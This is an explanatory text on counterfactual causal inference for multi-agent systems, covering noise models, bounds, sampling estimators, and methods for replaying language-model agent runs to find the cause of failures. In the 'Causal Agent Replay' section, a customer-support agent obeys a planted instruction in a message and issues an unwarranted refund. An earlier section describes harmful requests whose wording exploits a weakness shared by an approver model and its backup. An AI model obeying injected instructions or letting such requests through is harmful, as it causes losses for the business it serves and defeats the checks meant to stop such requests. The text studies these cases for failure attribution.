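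This is the weak form of the assumption, in which different noise values may lead to the same outcome. Some earlier work used a strong form, in which a higher noise value always gives a strictly higher outcome. Under the strong form, we can recover the exact noise from the record, and the counterfactual is a single value instead of a probability. The strong form may suit a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, but it can't fit our example. With two outcomes, it allows only two noise values, and the higher one would have to mean harm under every treatment, so C and E would have the same harm rate.

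### The choice of ordering

Triantafyllou and colleagues point out in their later paper that every MMDP has a representation that satisfies noise monotonicity, so the assumption can't conflict with the data and restricts only the counterfactuals. A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence for it, and support has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. If E is a lower dose of C, for instance, it is plausible that E harms only patients whom C would also harm. If some patients are allergic to E but not to C, the assumption is false.

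The order in which we rank the outcomes can change the answer when there are more than two, but not when there are only two. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, there are four possible next states. The recorded action leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and state 2 occurred. The alternative action has probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If we order the states 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative would certainly have led to state 3, but if we swap the last two, it would certainly have led to state 4.

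A ranking from healthy to dead may be reasonable for a single scale of severity. It is harder to defend for a patient with four vital signs, since low blood pressure with normal oxygen does not clearly rank above or below normal blood pressure with low oxygen. The identification theorem also requires the agents' actions to be monotonic. It is unclear what it would mean to rank antibiotics above ventilation, and a wrong ordering can cause large errors.

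### Counterfactual stability and Gumbel-max models

The first ordering in that example has an odd consequence. The alternative action makes state 3 less likely than before and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, yet it supposedly moves the patient from state 2 to state 3. Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability to rule this out. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the recorded action and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative can't lead to outcome $j$ whenever

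$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}.$$

An outcome can therefore replace the recorded one only if its probability has risen by a larger factor, or fallen by a smaller one. In the four-state example, this excludes states 1 and 3 but allows 2 and 4.

With two outcomes, stability determines a single answer. For patients whom C spares, switching to E makes the recorded outcome more likely and harm less likely, so stability implies that E would spare them too. No patient is then vulnerable to E alone, so $q$ is 0.3 and the answer is again 0.5. With three or more outcomes, stability is generally consistent with a range of answers.

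Oberst and Sontag get a single answer from a particular model that satisfies stability, the Gumbel-max SCM. It gives every possible outcome $j$ its own noise term $g_j$, drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the highest score:

$$Y = \arg\max_j \big\{\log P(Y = j \mid \mathbf{x}) + g_j\big\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the setting of $Y$'s direct causes. To answer a counterfactual question, we sample noise terms that make the recorded outcome score highest, replace the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and see which outcome now scores highest. This works for any discrete distribution and needs no ordering. For the four states, the assumptions give very different answers:

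| Assumption | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise monotonicity, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Independence across actions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The principle behind stability is easier to defend than the exact figures of 0.77 and 0.23, which assume that each outcome has its own independent noise term drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish this mechanism from others that produce the same probabilities.

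### Drawing a fresh outcome

The last row of the table relies on an opposite kind of assumption. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) train a reinforcement-learning agent in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* by crediting each action with its contribution to the result of a run. They assume that what happens after one combination of state and action is independent of what would have happened after any other. This makes simulation simple, because we reuse the recorded outcome when the state and action match the record and otherwise draw a new one from the usual probabilities.

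This independence concerns a single variable and is separate from the assumption that different variables have independent noise terms. Under it, the patient's response to C gives no information about their response to E, so the answer for the harmed patient is 0.3, the same as for a new patient.

Li and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that any MDP has a representation that satisfies it, with the same optimal policy. But Triantafyllou and colleagues can say the same of noise monotonicity, so this argument doesn't settle whether the answer is 0.3 or 0.5, and someone investigating one patient's death needs the correct counterfactual. The argument is a better defence in training, where a learning agent needs the optimal policy to be preserved. Li and colleagues prove that replacing the original rewards with their credits preserves it.

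Independence is plausible when new randomness follows each action, as when a game rolls a new die for each move, but implausible when a lasting trait affects the response to both treatments. It can also make outcomes differ when they should be the same. If the clinician replaces the AI's recommendation with D, the patient takes the same drug whether the AI recommended C or E. A model that lists the recommendation among the direct causes of the outcome would still draw the two outcomes separately. That wouldn't change their averages, but it would add spurious variance to the difference between them, and the state scores divide up that variance.

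### Bounds in place of a single number

If we can't defend any of these assumptions, we can report every answer that fits the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does this for a single decision-maker. It starts from a general model in which each noise value is a complete list of what would happen after each action in each state. Our example has four such lists, one for each kind of patient. With ten states and three actions there are $10^{30}$ such lists, too many to search by brute force.

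They prove that the search reduces to short formulas. Suppose the recorded outcome had probability $p$ under the recorded action, and the outcome we are asking about has probability $p'$ under the alternative. Without further assumptions, its counterfactual probability lies between

$$\max\Big(0,\; \frac{p' - (1-p)}{p}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\Big(1,\; \frac{p'}{p}\Big).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $p' = 0.3$, this gives the range from 0 to 0.5.

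Wide ranges compound over many steps, so Lally and colleagues narrow them with two conditions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. They apply both conditions only to the recorded transition. Harm under E must then be at least as likely for this patient as for a new one, which narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.5.

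The second condition excludes some counterfactual probabilities that Gumbel-max models produce. In a three-state example, one state could have followed the recorded action but didn't. Its probability under the alternative action is 0.6, and the Gumbel-max model gives it a counterfactual probability of 0.65. The two conditions together fix the counterfactual probability at 0.6. Noise monotonicity would make it 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on how the states are ordered.

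The conditions help more in some environments than in others. In a highly random gridworld, they reduced the average width of the ranges from 0.65 to 0.55. In the sepsis simulator, the average width was about 0.14 with or without them.

If a model's counterfactuals are wrong, the changes recommended using it can be wrong too. Lally and colleagues compared policies chosen using Gumbel-max models with policies chosen to do best in the worst case. They evaluated both in the worst model compatible with the data and the two conditions. In the sepsis simulator, the average value was −85 for the Gumbel-max policies and 1,660 for the policies chosen for the worst case.

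These bounds assume the transition probabilities are known. In a follow-up, Lally and colleagues allowed for probabilities estimated from a limited number of runs. If the harm rates in our example were known only to lie between 0.55 and 0.65 for C and between 0.25 and 0.35 for E, the range without further assumptions would widen from 0–0.5 to 0–0.64. In one gridworld, the average bounds on a policy's return were 249 and 387 with known probabilities, and 183 and 398 with estimates from 10,000 runs. They also looked for the fewest action changes that would guarantee a better result, and found that Gumbel-max models often gave too few.

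Neither paper bounds agent-specific effects, which can involve three worlds at once, but we can do so by hand for the patient who died after two rounds of C. Given that C failed, D would have worked with probability between 0.714 and 1, and E with probability between 0.286 and 0.714. We keep the assumption that different variables have independent noise, and count the agents first, as in the theorem of Triantafyllou and colleagues:

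| | Noise monotonicity | Independence across actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect on survival | 0.543 | 0.68 | 0.543 to 0.886 |
| Agents' part | 0.429 | 0.48 | 0.429 to 0.6 |
| Environment's part | 0.114 | 0.2 | 0.114 to 0.286 |

Noise monotonicity gives the lowest possible value in every row. When a transition has only two outcomes, this assumption keeps the counterfactual as close to the record as the probabilities allow, so it suits someone who wants to avoid overstating an effect. The agents' share of the total is 79% under noise monotonicity and ranges from 60% to 84% without it. An investigator could therefore report that the clinician's response accounts for most of the effect in this order of counting, without knowing how each patient's responses to the three drugs are related.

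### The objection to comparing worlds

Some statisticians object to relying on such assumptions at all. James Robins and Thomas Richardson argue that no experiment could test a claim about how a person's outcome in one world relates to the same person's behaviour in another. They prefer causal models whose assumptions each involve only one world. Under those models, data generally can't determine natural direct and indirect effects exactly, but they can still bound them. Ryan Andrews and Vanessa Didelez add that the usual cross-world assumption is hard to justify from background knowledge and can fail even when the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

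The objection applies fully to agent-specific effects. The nurse in our example acts on the condition the patient would have had in another world, and the number of deaths depends entirely on how that condition is related to the one the patient actually has.

One reply is to estimate an interventional effect instead. This replaces the response that this clinician would have had to this patient with a random draw from clinicians' responses to similar patients after E. A trial could measure this effect by assigning responses in that way, but the result no longer describes what happens through anyone's actual response. Suppose E would prompt an override for half of the patients, none of whom would benefit, while the other half would be saved by an override that E would never prompt. E then saves nobody through the clinician. But if we can't tell the halves apart and assign overrides at random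 to half of all patients, we save a quarter of them, so the interventional effect is 0.25.

Separable effects instead split the action into components that someone could change separately. Robins and Richardson's example is a cigarette without nicotine, which separates the effects of nicotine from those of the rest of the smoke. An AI's recommendation also has two components, the treatment shown on the clinician's screen and the order that goes through if the clinician does nothing. In a simulated ward, experimenters could display E while setting C as the default order, and measure the effect of the display alone. This works for the clinician's first response. Afterwards, the clinician sees a patient who received C, whereas an agent-specific effect requires responses to the patient who would have received E. Over several rounds, the experiment therefore measures a practical effect of the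 display, but not the agent-specific effect.

If we know how a simulator uses its random numbers, we can observe both worlds by running it twice with the same numbers and a different action, without a cross-world assumption. But the answer depends on the code. A program that draws one number per patient and compares it with each treatment's threshold gives 0.5 for our example, while one that draws a separate number for each treatment gives 0.3. Both programs reproduce the harm rates exactly, so a programmer could change the counterfactual without any user noticing. If we know the noise, we know what would have happened in the simulator, but not which program resembles real patients.

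### When agents share their noise

The point values above, and the bounds for the patient who died, still depend on the assumption that different variables have independent noise terms. This assumption is doubtful if the noise represents frailty. A patient who is frail in the first round is still frail in the second, so the two noise terms are related, and the failure of C in one round is evidence about the next. If we can measure frailty, we can fix this by including it in the state.

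Agents built on the same model raise a similar problem. Suppose the approver passes half of harmful requests, and the backup, which runs on the same model, passes 90%. If their noise is independent, refusing a request that the approver passed changes expected harm by −0.1. But if both agents pass a request because its wording exploits a weakness they share, the approver's mistake is evidence about what the backup would have done. In the extreme case, one noise term drives both decisions, and the approver passes a request when the noise is at most 0.5 and the backup when it is at most 0.9. The backup would then pass every request that the approver passes, so refusing would have had no effect.

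Retraining the backup would also achieve less than it seems. If the retrained backup passes 20% of harmful requests but shares the approver's noise, it passes 40% of the harmful requests that the approver passes, so the effect of refusing is −0.6 instead of −0.8.

Agents that share a model can still have independent noise. If the recorded state includes the full request and everything else the agents saw, and we know how each agent responds to that exact input, the remaining randomness comes from sampling, which can be independent. The noise becomes dependent when we summarize requests as "harmful" and use average approval rates, because the wording of the request is then a hidden common cause. The formula for noise monotonicity can't correct for this, since it treats one variable at a time, and Triantafyllou and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work. If we knew only the 50%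 and 90% approval rates and allowed any dependence between the two agents, the backup would have passed this request with probability between 0.8 and 1, and the effect of refusing would lie between −0.2 and 0.

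## Estimating the effects in a simulator

Once we have chosen a model of the noise, we can estimate the effects by running a simulator many times with noise that fits the record. Triantafyllou and colleagues obtained their sepsis and gridworld figures this way. More runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct errors in the model.

### The sampling algorithm

Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2024 algorithm estimates an agent-specific effect from one recorded run. It first draws a value consistent with the run for every noise term. In their model, each recorded value confines its noise term to an interval between 0 and 1, and the algorithm draws uniformly from that interval. For the patient who died after two rounds of C, the environment's noise lies between 0.3 and 1 in both rounds.

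The algorithm uses this noise to simulate the run again with the changed action. All agents follow their own policies, and the algorithm stores the effect agents' actions. It then replays the run with the changed action set back to the recorded one, using the stored actions for the effect agents and the recorded actions for everyone else, so it only has to recompute the states. The replay must use the same noise because we want to apply this clinician's responses to this patient.

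After the last draw, the algorithm computes the share of replays that ended in the outcome of interest. It then subtracts 1 if the recorded run also ended in that outcome.

Here are three possible draws for the patient who died, with the clinician as the effect agent. The clinician's noise in the second round makes no difference, because the clinician always accepts C.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
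|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's noise, first round | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Environment's noise, first round | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Environment's noise, second round | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Changed run: response to E | gives D | accepts E | gives D |
| Changed run: patient | survives | survives | dies |
| Replay: first treatment | D | C | D |
| Replay: patient | survives | dies | dies |

From these draws, we would estimate a total effect of 2/3 and a clinician-specific effect of 1/3. With more draws, the estimates approach 0.543 and 0.429. The sepsis experiments used 100 draws. With that many, the clinician-specific estimate here would have a standard error of about 0.05.

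We can use the same draws to estimate the environment's part of the effect, which is 0.114. In each draw, we subtract the result of the replay from the result of the changed run. The two results usually agree, so the average difference over 100 draws has a standard error of only 0.03. If we estimated the two averages from separate draws, the standard error of their difference would be 0.07.

### When the estimate is unbiased

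An estimator is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that their algorithm is unbiased for any number of draws, even if the simulator's model differs from the true one. The proof assumes that the noise terms are independent, that both models satisfy noise monotonicity, and that the two models produce the same probabilities for every recorded variable and rank each variable's values in the same order.

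The guarantee covers an action that we choose before seeing its estimate. In the sepsis experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues kept the actions whose estimated total effect was at least 0.8. With 100 draws, an action whose true effect is 0.75 has about a 15% chance of being overestimated enough to pass that threshold. The estimates for the selected actions are therefore probably somewhat too high. Estimating their effects again from a new set of draws would correct this.

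### Sampling within sampling

State scores take more work to estimate because they depend on how much uncertainty remains once we know the noise up to a certain step. The algorithm that Triantafyllou and colleagues published in 2025 therefore uses two loops. The outer loop draws the noise up to that step. For each draw, the inner loop repeatedly draws the remaining noise and computes the difference between the replay and the changed run. The algorithm calculates the variance of this difference within each inner loop, then averages the variances over the outer draws. The drop in this average from one step to the next gives the state's share.

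*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) studies the general case of putting one sampling estimate inside another. If the outer calculation is not linear in the inner average, the result is generally biased, and more outer draws alone do not remove the bias. Nested sampling also needs about 1,000 times as many draws to make the typical error ten times smaller, even when the outer function is smooth, while ordinary sampling needs 100 times as many.

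The variance calculation is biased because it squares the inner average. It divides by the number of inner draws instead of that number minus one, so with 20 inner draws its variances are 5% too small on average. Triantafyllou and colleagues report using 100 samples for the effects and another 20 for the conditional variance. If the 20 are the inner draws, the bias has little effect on the scores, as long as the total variance comes from the same procedure. For the patient who died, the two variances of 0.101 and 0.082 would shrink to 0.096 and 0.078, and the clinician's share would still be 19%.

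Dividing by one less than the number of inner draws would remove the bias in the variances. Two inner draws are then enough, since half the squared difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Rainforth and colleagues show more generally that a product of inner averages can be rewritten as a single average over independent draws, so the error again shrinks at the ordinary rate.

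Each score is the difference between two noisy estimates, so sampling error is a bigger problem for small scores. With 100 outer and 20 inner draws, the clinician's 19% share would have a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. A state with no influence could get a score of the wrong sign.

### Six agents on a graph

We need a case where we know the right answer to find out how much a wrong model matters. Triantafyllou and colleagues built one in 2024. Six agents start at the same node of a graph and move through three columns of three nodes each to a final column of three. At each step, an agent moves up, down or straight ahead. The team succeeds if two agents reach each final node.

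All agents move at random from the first node. After that, they follow a common rule, which is to go straight if at most two agents are at the node and otherwise sometimes move towards a row with fewer than two. Agent 1 ignores the rule and moves at random 5% of the time, agent 2 does so 10% of the time, and so on up to 30% for agent 6. One agent's move can therefore change the others' moves by making a node crowded.

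Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.75. For each action, they computed the true agent-specific effect for all 31 non-empty sets of effect agents that the other five agents can form. This gave them more than 26,000 true values to compare with estimates from deliberately faulty models.

In one test, they gave the algorithm wrong probabilities of random movement. When the errors were at most 0.05, the estimates were still fairly accurate, especially for small effects. An error of 0.05 is large for agent 1, whose true probability is 0.05, but modest for agent 6. The test is still mild, because the assumed policies had the right form and only one number in each was wrong. A model of a clinician could also be wrong about which situations lead to an override, and the test did not cover that kind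 of error.

In the other test, the policies were right but the ordering of the actions was wrong. The true ordering was up, down, straight. Some wrong orderings caused large errors, but the reverse of the true one caused only small errors.

Triantafyllou and colleagues call this result interesting without explaining it, but it follows from their own formula for noise monotonicity. Reversing the order replaces each $P(X \le x)$ with $1 - P(X < x)$ and each $P(X < x)$ with $1 - P(X \le x)$, so the formula becomes

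$$\min_i\big[1 - P(X < x^i \mid pa^i)\big] - \max_i\big[1 - P(X \le x^i \mid pa^i)\big] = \min_i P(X \le x^i \mid pa^i) - \max_i P(X < x^i \mid pa^i).$$

Reversing the order of the actions relabels noise $u$ as $1-u$ and leaves every counterfactual unchanged, so the small errors must come from sampling. The six possible orderings of three actions therefore give only three different models, which differ in the action they put in the middle. An investigator needs to know which action belongs in the middle, but the order of the other two doesn't matter.

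### Stable trends and single values

Nobody knows the true ordering in the sepsis simulator, or even whether one exists, so Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with five other orderings chosen at random. The average effects still followed the same trends as trust in the AI rose. They did the same for the 2025 experiments and found similar patterns, particularly in the average percentages attributed to the agents and the environment. In both papers, they conclude that their findings are robust to the choice of ordering.

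This is compatible with the large errors in the graph environment, where each estimate was compared with its true value. The sepsis tests compared averages over thousands of actions, so changes in individual effects can cancel out. For example, if a new ordering raises the effect of one action from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of another from 0.6 to 0.2, the average stays the same.

Lally and colleagues show that a questionable model can still produce accurate averages. They used up to 100 gridworld runs recorded under a poor policy to predict how well a better policy would do. The Gumbel-max model's average prediction was close to the true return. Any model that matches the transition probabilities should achieve this, because counterfactual predictions average out to the forward-looking prediction. Yet the same data were consistent with a wide range of counterfactual probabilities for individual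 transitions. The sepsis averages cover only selected failures, so matching the transition probabilities doesn't guarantee that even those averages are accurate.

At full trust, the clinician-specific effect is also zero by definition, so no choice of ordering could have changed that end of the curve.

Five orderings are also a small sample. The AI's eight treatments alone can be ranked in 40,320 ways, or 20,160 if we count each ranking and its reverse as one. All five orderings satisfy noise monotonicity, so the tests don't cover models that violate it, such as one in which a patient's responses to different treatments are independent. Someone investigating a single death should compute that patient's effect under several orderings and models and report the range.

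The 2025 paper includes two further checks, mainly of sampling error. For the gridworld, Triantafyllou and colleagues computed the true values directly and found that they lay within the standard errors of the estimates from five random seeds, both when they changed the actor's pickup and when they changed the planner's instruction. But they had designed the penalties to satisfy noise monotonicity in numerical order, and everything else in that environment is deterministic, so the close match shows that the sampling works when noise monotonicity holds.

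For sepsis, the estimates for each selected action varied little across ten seeds, apart from a few outliers. This suggests that 100 draws are enough for most of the effects. It doesn't show that the ordering is correct, because an incorrect ordering would give nearly the same wrong estimate with every seed.

### What the calculation costs

The 2024 experiments took about 2.5 hours for the graph and 7.5 hours for sepsis on a machine with 48 processor cores. Larger problems can take far longer. To divide the agents' part exactly by the Shapley value, we need the effect for every non-empty set of agents, which means 3 sets for two agents, 63 for six, and more than a million for twenty.

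Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest adapting a sampling method that Ruoxi Jia and colleagues developed for valuing training data. The number of effects we need to estimate then grows roughly in proportion to $n(\log n)^2$ for $n$ agents, and the approximate scores still add up to the whole. For twenty agents, $n(\log n)^2$ is about 180, which we multiply by a constant that depends on the accuracy we want.

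The exponential running time is less serious when querying the agents takes most of the time. In the gridworld, the language model that acted as the planner took more than 90% of the time needed to sample one counterfactual run, and the two actors took most of the rest. The algorithm queries the agents only in the changed run, so we can simulate that run once per draw and reuse it for all sets of effect agents with little extra computation. Measuring how much the planner steered the actors takes longer, because the actors have to respond to the pinned instructions in a new run.

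Triantafyllou and colleagues note that a faster, less capable language model would make the method easier to scale. A system designer could switch models, but this wouldn't work for investigating a recorded run, since a different model might have responded differently. Storing the planner's responses is safer if they are deterministic. In the gridworld, chance affects only the penalties, which the planner never sees, so its responses would be the same in every draw.

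The computation needed for state scores grows in proportion to the number of steps between the action and the outcome, because each step needs its own nested calculation. With 100 outer and 20 inner draws, each step requires 2,000 changed runs, compared with 100 for all the agents' effects together.

We can reduce this computation by scoring blocks of consecutive steps. With blocks of five, a run of 20 steps needs 4 nested calculations instead of 20. A block's score is the sum of the scores its steps would have had, so the blocks still account for the whole effect. We can then look more closely at only the blocks with large scores.

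If a single state accounts for almost all the variance, a binary search is faster still. We check how much variance remains halfway through the run. If most of it remains, the decisive state comes later; otherwise it comes earlier. We then repeat the check on the half that contains it, which takes about four or five calculations in total for 20 steps. The result would be misleading for a run with several important states, because the search follows only one half at each stage. We can't tell in advance which kind of run we have. The sepsis runs mostly had few important states, but someone investigating a different system would first have to check some runs in full.

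Bounds can be faster to compute than sampling estimates because they come from formulas. In the sepsis simulator, Lally and colleagues took an average of 688 seconds to compute bounds on all the counterfactual transition probabilities for one recorded run, compared with 2,940 seconds to estimate the probabilities by sampling from a Gumbel-max model. In their other environments, computing the bounds was 11 to 251 times faster. Limited computing power is therefore not a reason to report one number instead of a range when there is a single decision-maker.

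## Replaying runs of language-model agents

The sampling algorithm needs transition probabilities or a simulator that supplies them. Neither exists for most systems in which language models call tools and send each other messages. The state includes all the text an agent has received and everything in the files, databases and websites it can reach. The same state almost never occurs twice, so we can't estimate the probabilities by counting transitions. Developers instead go back to a step in a recorded run, change something, and let the models and tools continue from there.

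### Fresh noise instead of inferred noise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing it from a probability distribution. The noise in a model call is the random numbers used for these draws. Most logs contain only the resulting text, but someone who runs the model can also store the numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how to generate a version of a student's essay that would earn a different score. The method records the Gumbel noise for each token, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates the text again with the same noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) treats an agent's actions similarly, and a simulator supplies separate noise for the environment.

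Exact replay is harder when another company hosts the model. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with the same random seed to such a model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls gave the same result. Stored noise also loses its meaning once two runs diverge, because the random numbers that chose the 40th word of a message in one run may choose a word in an unrelated sentence in the other.

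Most replay methods therefore keep the steps before the change as recorded and use fresh noise for the rest. This discards what the later part of the record shows about the noise. For the patient who died after two rounds of C, the probabilities of survival are:

| Noise | AI opens with C | AI opens with E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the record | 0 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| Fresh | 0.51 | 0.776 | 0.266 |

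If we reran the case with E and compared the result with the recorded death, we would get an effect of 0.776. But 0.51 of this would appear even if we reran the case without changing anything, because the patient was unlucky the first time. Subtracting that 0.51 leaves 0.266, the average effect for new patients.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The developer has the full log and wants to know which step caused the refund.

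Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay (CAR), models the run as an SCM:

$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n), y], \qquad a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the agent's full input at step $k$, including its instructions, tool descriptions and message history. The language model $\pi$ produces the action $a_k$, a tool returns the result $o_k$, and $y$ is the outcome's score, between 0 and 1. A user can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from some step onwards.

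CAR's basic intervention is to redraw the action at step $k$ from the same model with the same input. It holds all earlier steps at their recorded values and runs the remaining steps to the end. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes. The effect of the step is the share of bad outcomes in the reruns minus the recorded outcome, and CAR reports both numbers with confidence intervals. If 4 of 20 reruns ended badly, the 95% interval for the probability of a bad outcome would run from 0.08 to 0.42.

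Redrawing an action can miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently. If the approver passed every harmful request, redrawing its decision would have no effect, but forcing a refusal would still have an effect of −0.1.

A bigger difficulty is that redrawing a step also redraws every later step. Suppose the support agent obeys the planted instruction in 40% of attempts, and no other step involves any chance:

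| Rerun starts at | Share of bad outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Deciding to refund | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Issuing the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

The number for each step is a total effect, so it includes the effects of any changes in later steps. Looking up the order seems as important as deciding to refund only because rerunning from the lookup gives the agent another chance to make that decision.

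Shah chooses the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. In the table, this is the decision to refund. Deciding again at a later step no longer rescues the run.

The rule counts any detectable effect, however small, so its answer can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose 2% of the reruns that start just before the agent issues the refund end without one. Twenty reruns would probably all end in a refund, and the rule would choose the earlier decision. With thousands of reruns, it would choose the step that issues the refund, which Shah considers the wrong answer.

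### Tests with known answers

Shah tested CAR on two small synthetic models in which the cause was known. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the rule identified that step. In the other, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. For this case, CAR uses the Shapley value to divide the effect among steps, holding some at their recorded actions and redrawing the others.

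The analytic total of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The outcome is certain to be bad if we hold both steps at their recorded actions. Its probability falls to 0.3 if we redraw one and 0.09 if we redraw both. Each step's exact share is therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.3) = 0.455.$$

CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one. The unrounded estimates add up to 0.909, close to the correct total. Rerunning from the first step would have an effect of 0.91 and rerunning from the second would have an effect of 0.7, which together far exceed the total. The point-of-commitment rule would choose only the second step, even though both were necessary for the failure.

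The estimators work in these tests, but the tests use models with a few steps and a known structure, so they don't measure how often CAR finds the cause of a real agent's failure. Shah's demonstrations also use mock tools that always return the same results, so they leave out tools with lasting side effects, such as a real payment system.

Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's direct effect would require using the same random numbers in every branch, which is difficult once the agents' texts diverge. With shared numbers, a later step that received the same input would make the same choice, and looking up the order again would have no effect. But shared numbers alone would give a total effect, because an agent that received a different input could respond to it. To isolate the direct effect, we would also have to hold the later actions at their recorded values.

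### Replaced, rerun or only judged

Other methods from 2026 differ in how much they rerun. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small correction that would have turned a failed run into a success. CHIEF, introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to turn the log into a causal graph and search that graph for the original error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claiming something in an agent's history caused its behaviour requires evidence from an actual rerun.

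| | What changes | What runs again | What a model only judges | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | One step, redrawn | All later steps | Nothing, if a fixed rule scores the outcome | Synthetic models with known causes |
| CausalFlow | One step, rewritten by a model | Later steps, in programming tasks | The new outcome in other tasks | Repairs of 1,299 failed runs |
| CHIEF | One step, in a hypothetical correction | Nothing | The graph, the success criteria and the counterfactual | Agreement with annotated errors |
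| Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposal | The history shown to the agent | The same agent, from a restored state | Nothing about the effect of the change | Only the accuracy of restored states |

CausalFlow prompts a language model with the step, its context and feedback about the failure to generate three corrected versions. It counts the step as responsible if at least one version makes the run succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of the 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. However, 354 of these repairs were in mathematics, web search and medical browsing, where a model predicted the outcome instead of rerunning the task.

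Taking the best of three attempts can also make an irrelevant step look responsible. If each rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time. Even with a single attempt, a successful repair is weak evidence about the original cause. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that just asks the model to improve its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, although it made larger edits.

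When a planner and the agent that carries out its instructions are stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it keeps repeating the same instruction despite error messages. If the planner tries new approaches but the execution keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to the other agent. This is a reasonable way to find a bug, but CHIEF doesn't test what would have happened with a different instruction.

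*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding later actions fixed. The method corrects all steps up to a chosen point, attaches the recorded steps that followed, and has a model simulate the outcome. This resembles a state-specific effect, except that several steps may change at once and no tool responds to the corrections.

### Restoring the right state

A rerun can also mislead if it doesn't start from the state the original agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using tools that failed at random and a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each, and the copies' digital fingerprints matched those of the saved states. With the same random seed, the five copies always behaved alike. But restored runs differed from the original continuation in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when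 they failed 20%.

The saved states omitted the current position in the random-number sequence, so the restored runs got different tool failures. Saving that position eliminated the differences. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking the final results, because the script retried failed calls and always got the same grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does.

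They therefore want researchers to report how often an unedited rerun agrees with the original. An exact match matters for comparing two individual runs, but for average effects, restored and original runs only need similar distributions of outcomes. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of software agents, points out that more reruns can't make up for a faulty restoration, because averaging does not remove a systematic shift.

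The effect we measure also depends on what we restore. Suppose an agent deletes a file and then tells a colleague that the file is safe. If we correct the message but leave the file deleted, we measure a controlled direct effect of the message. To measure the total effect of the deletion, we have to start the replay before it, or both restore the file and correct the history.

### How accurate are the judges?

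Most failure-attribution benchmarks test whether a model can read a log and find the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first large one, Who&When, with logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method in that paper identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Papers still cite these numbers, but later models and methods do much better.

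In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models by simply prompting them. The same month, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that traces how errors spread from one step to the next. It also tested the method on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs.

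| Method | Benchmark | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Opus 4.8, prompted directly | Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| DeFA | Who&When, both | 72.3% | 52.7% |
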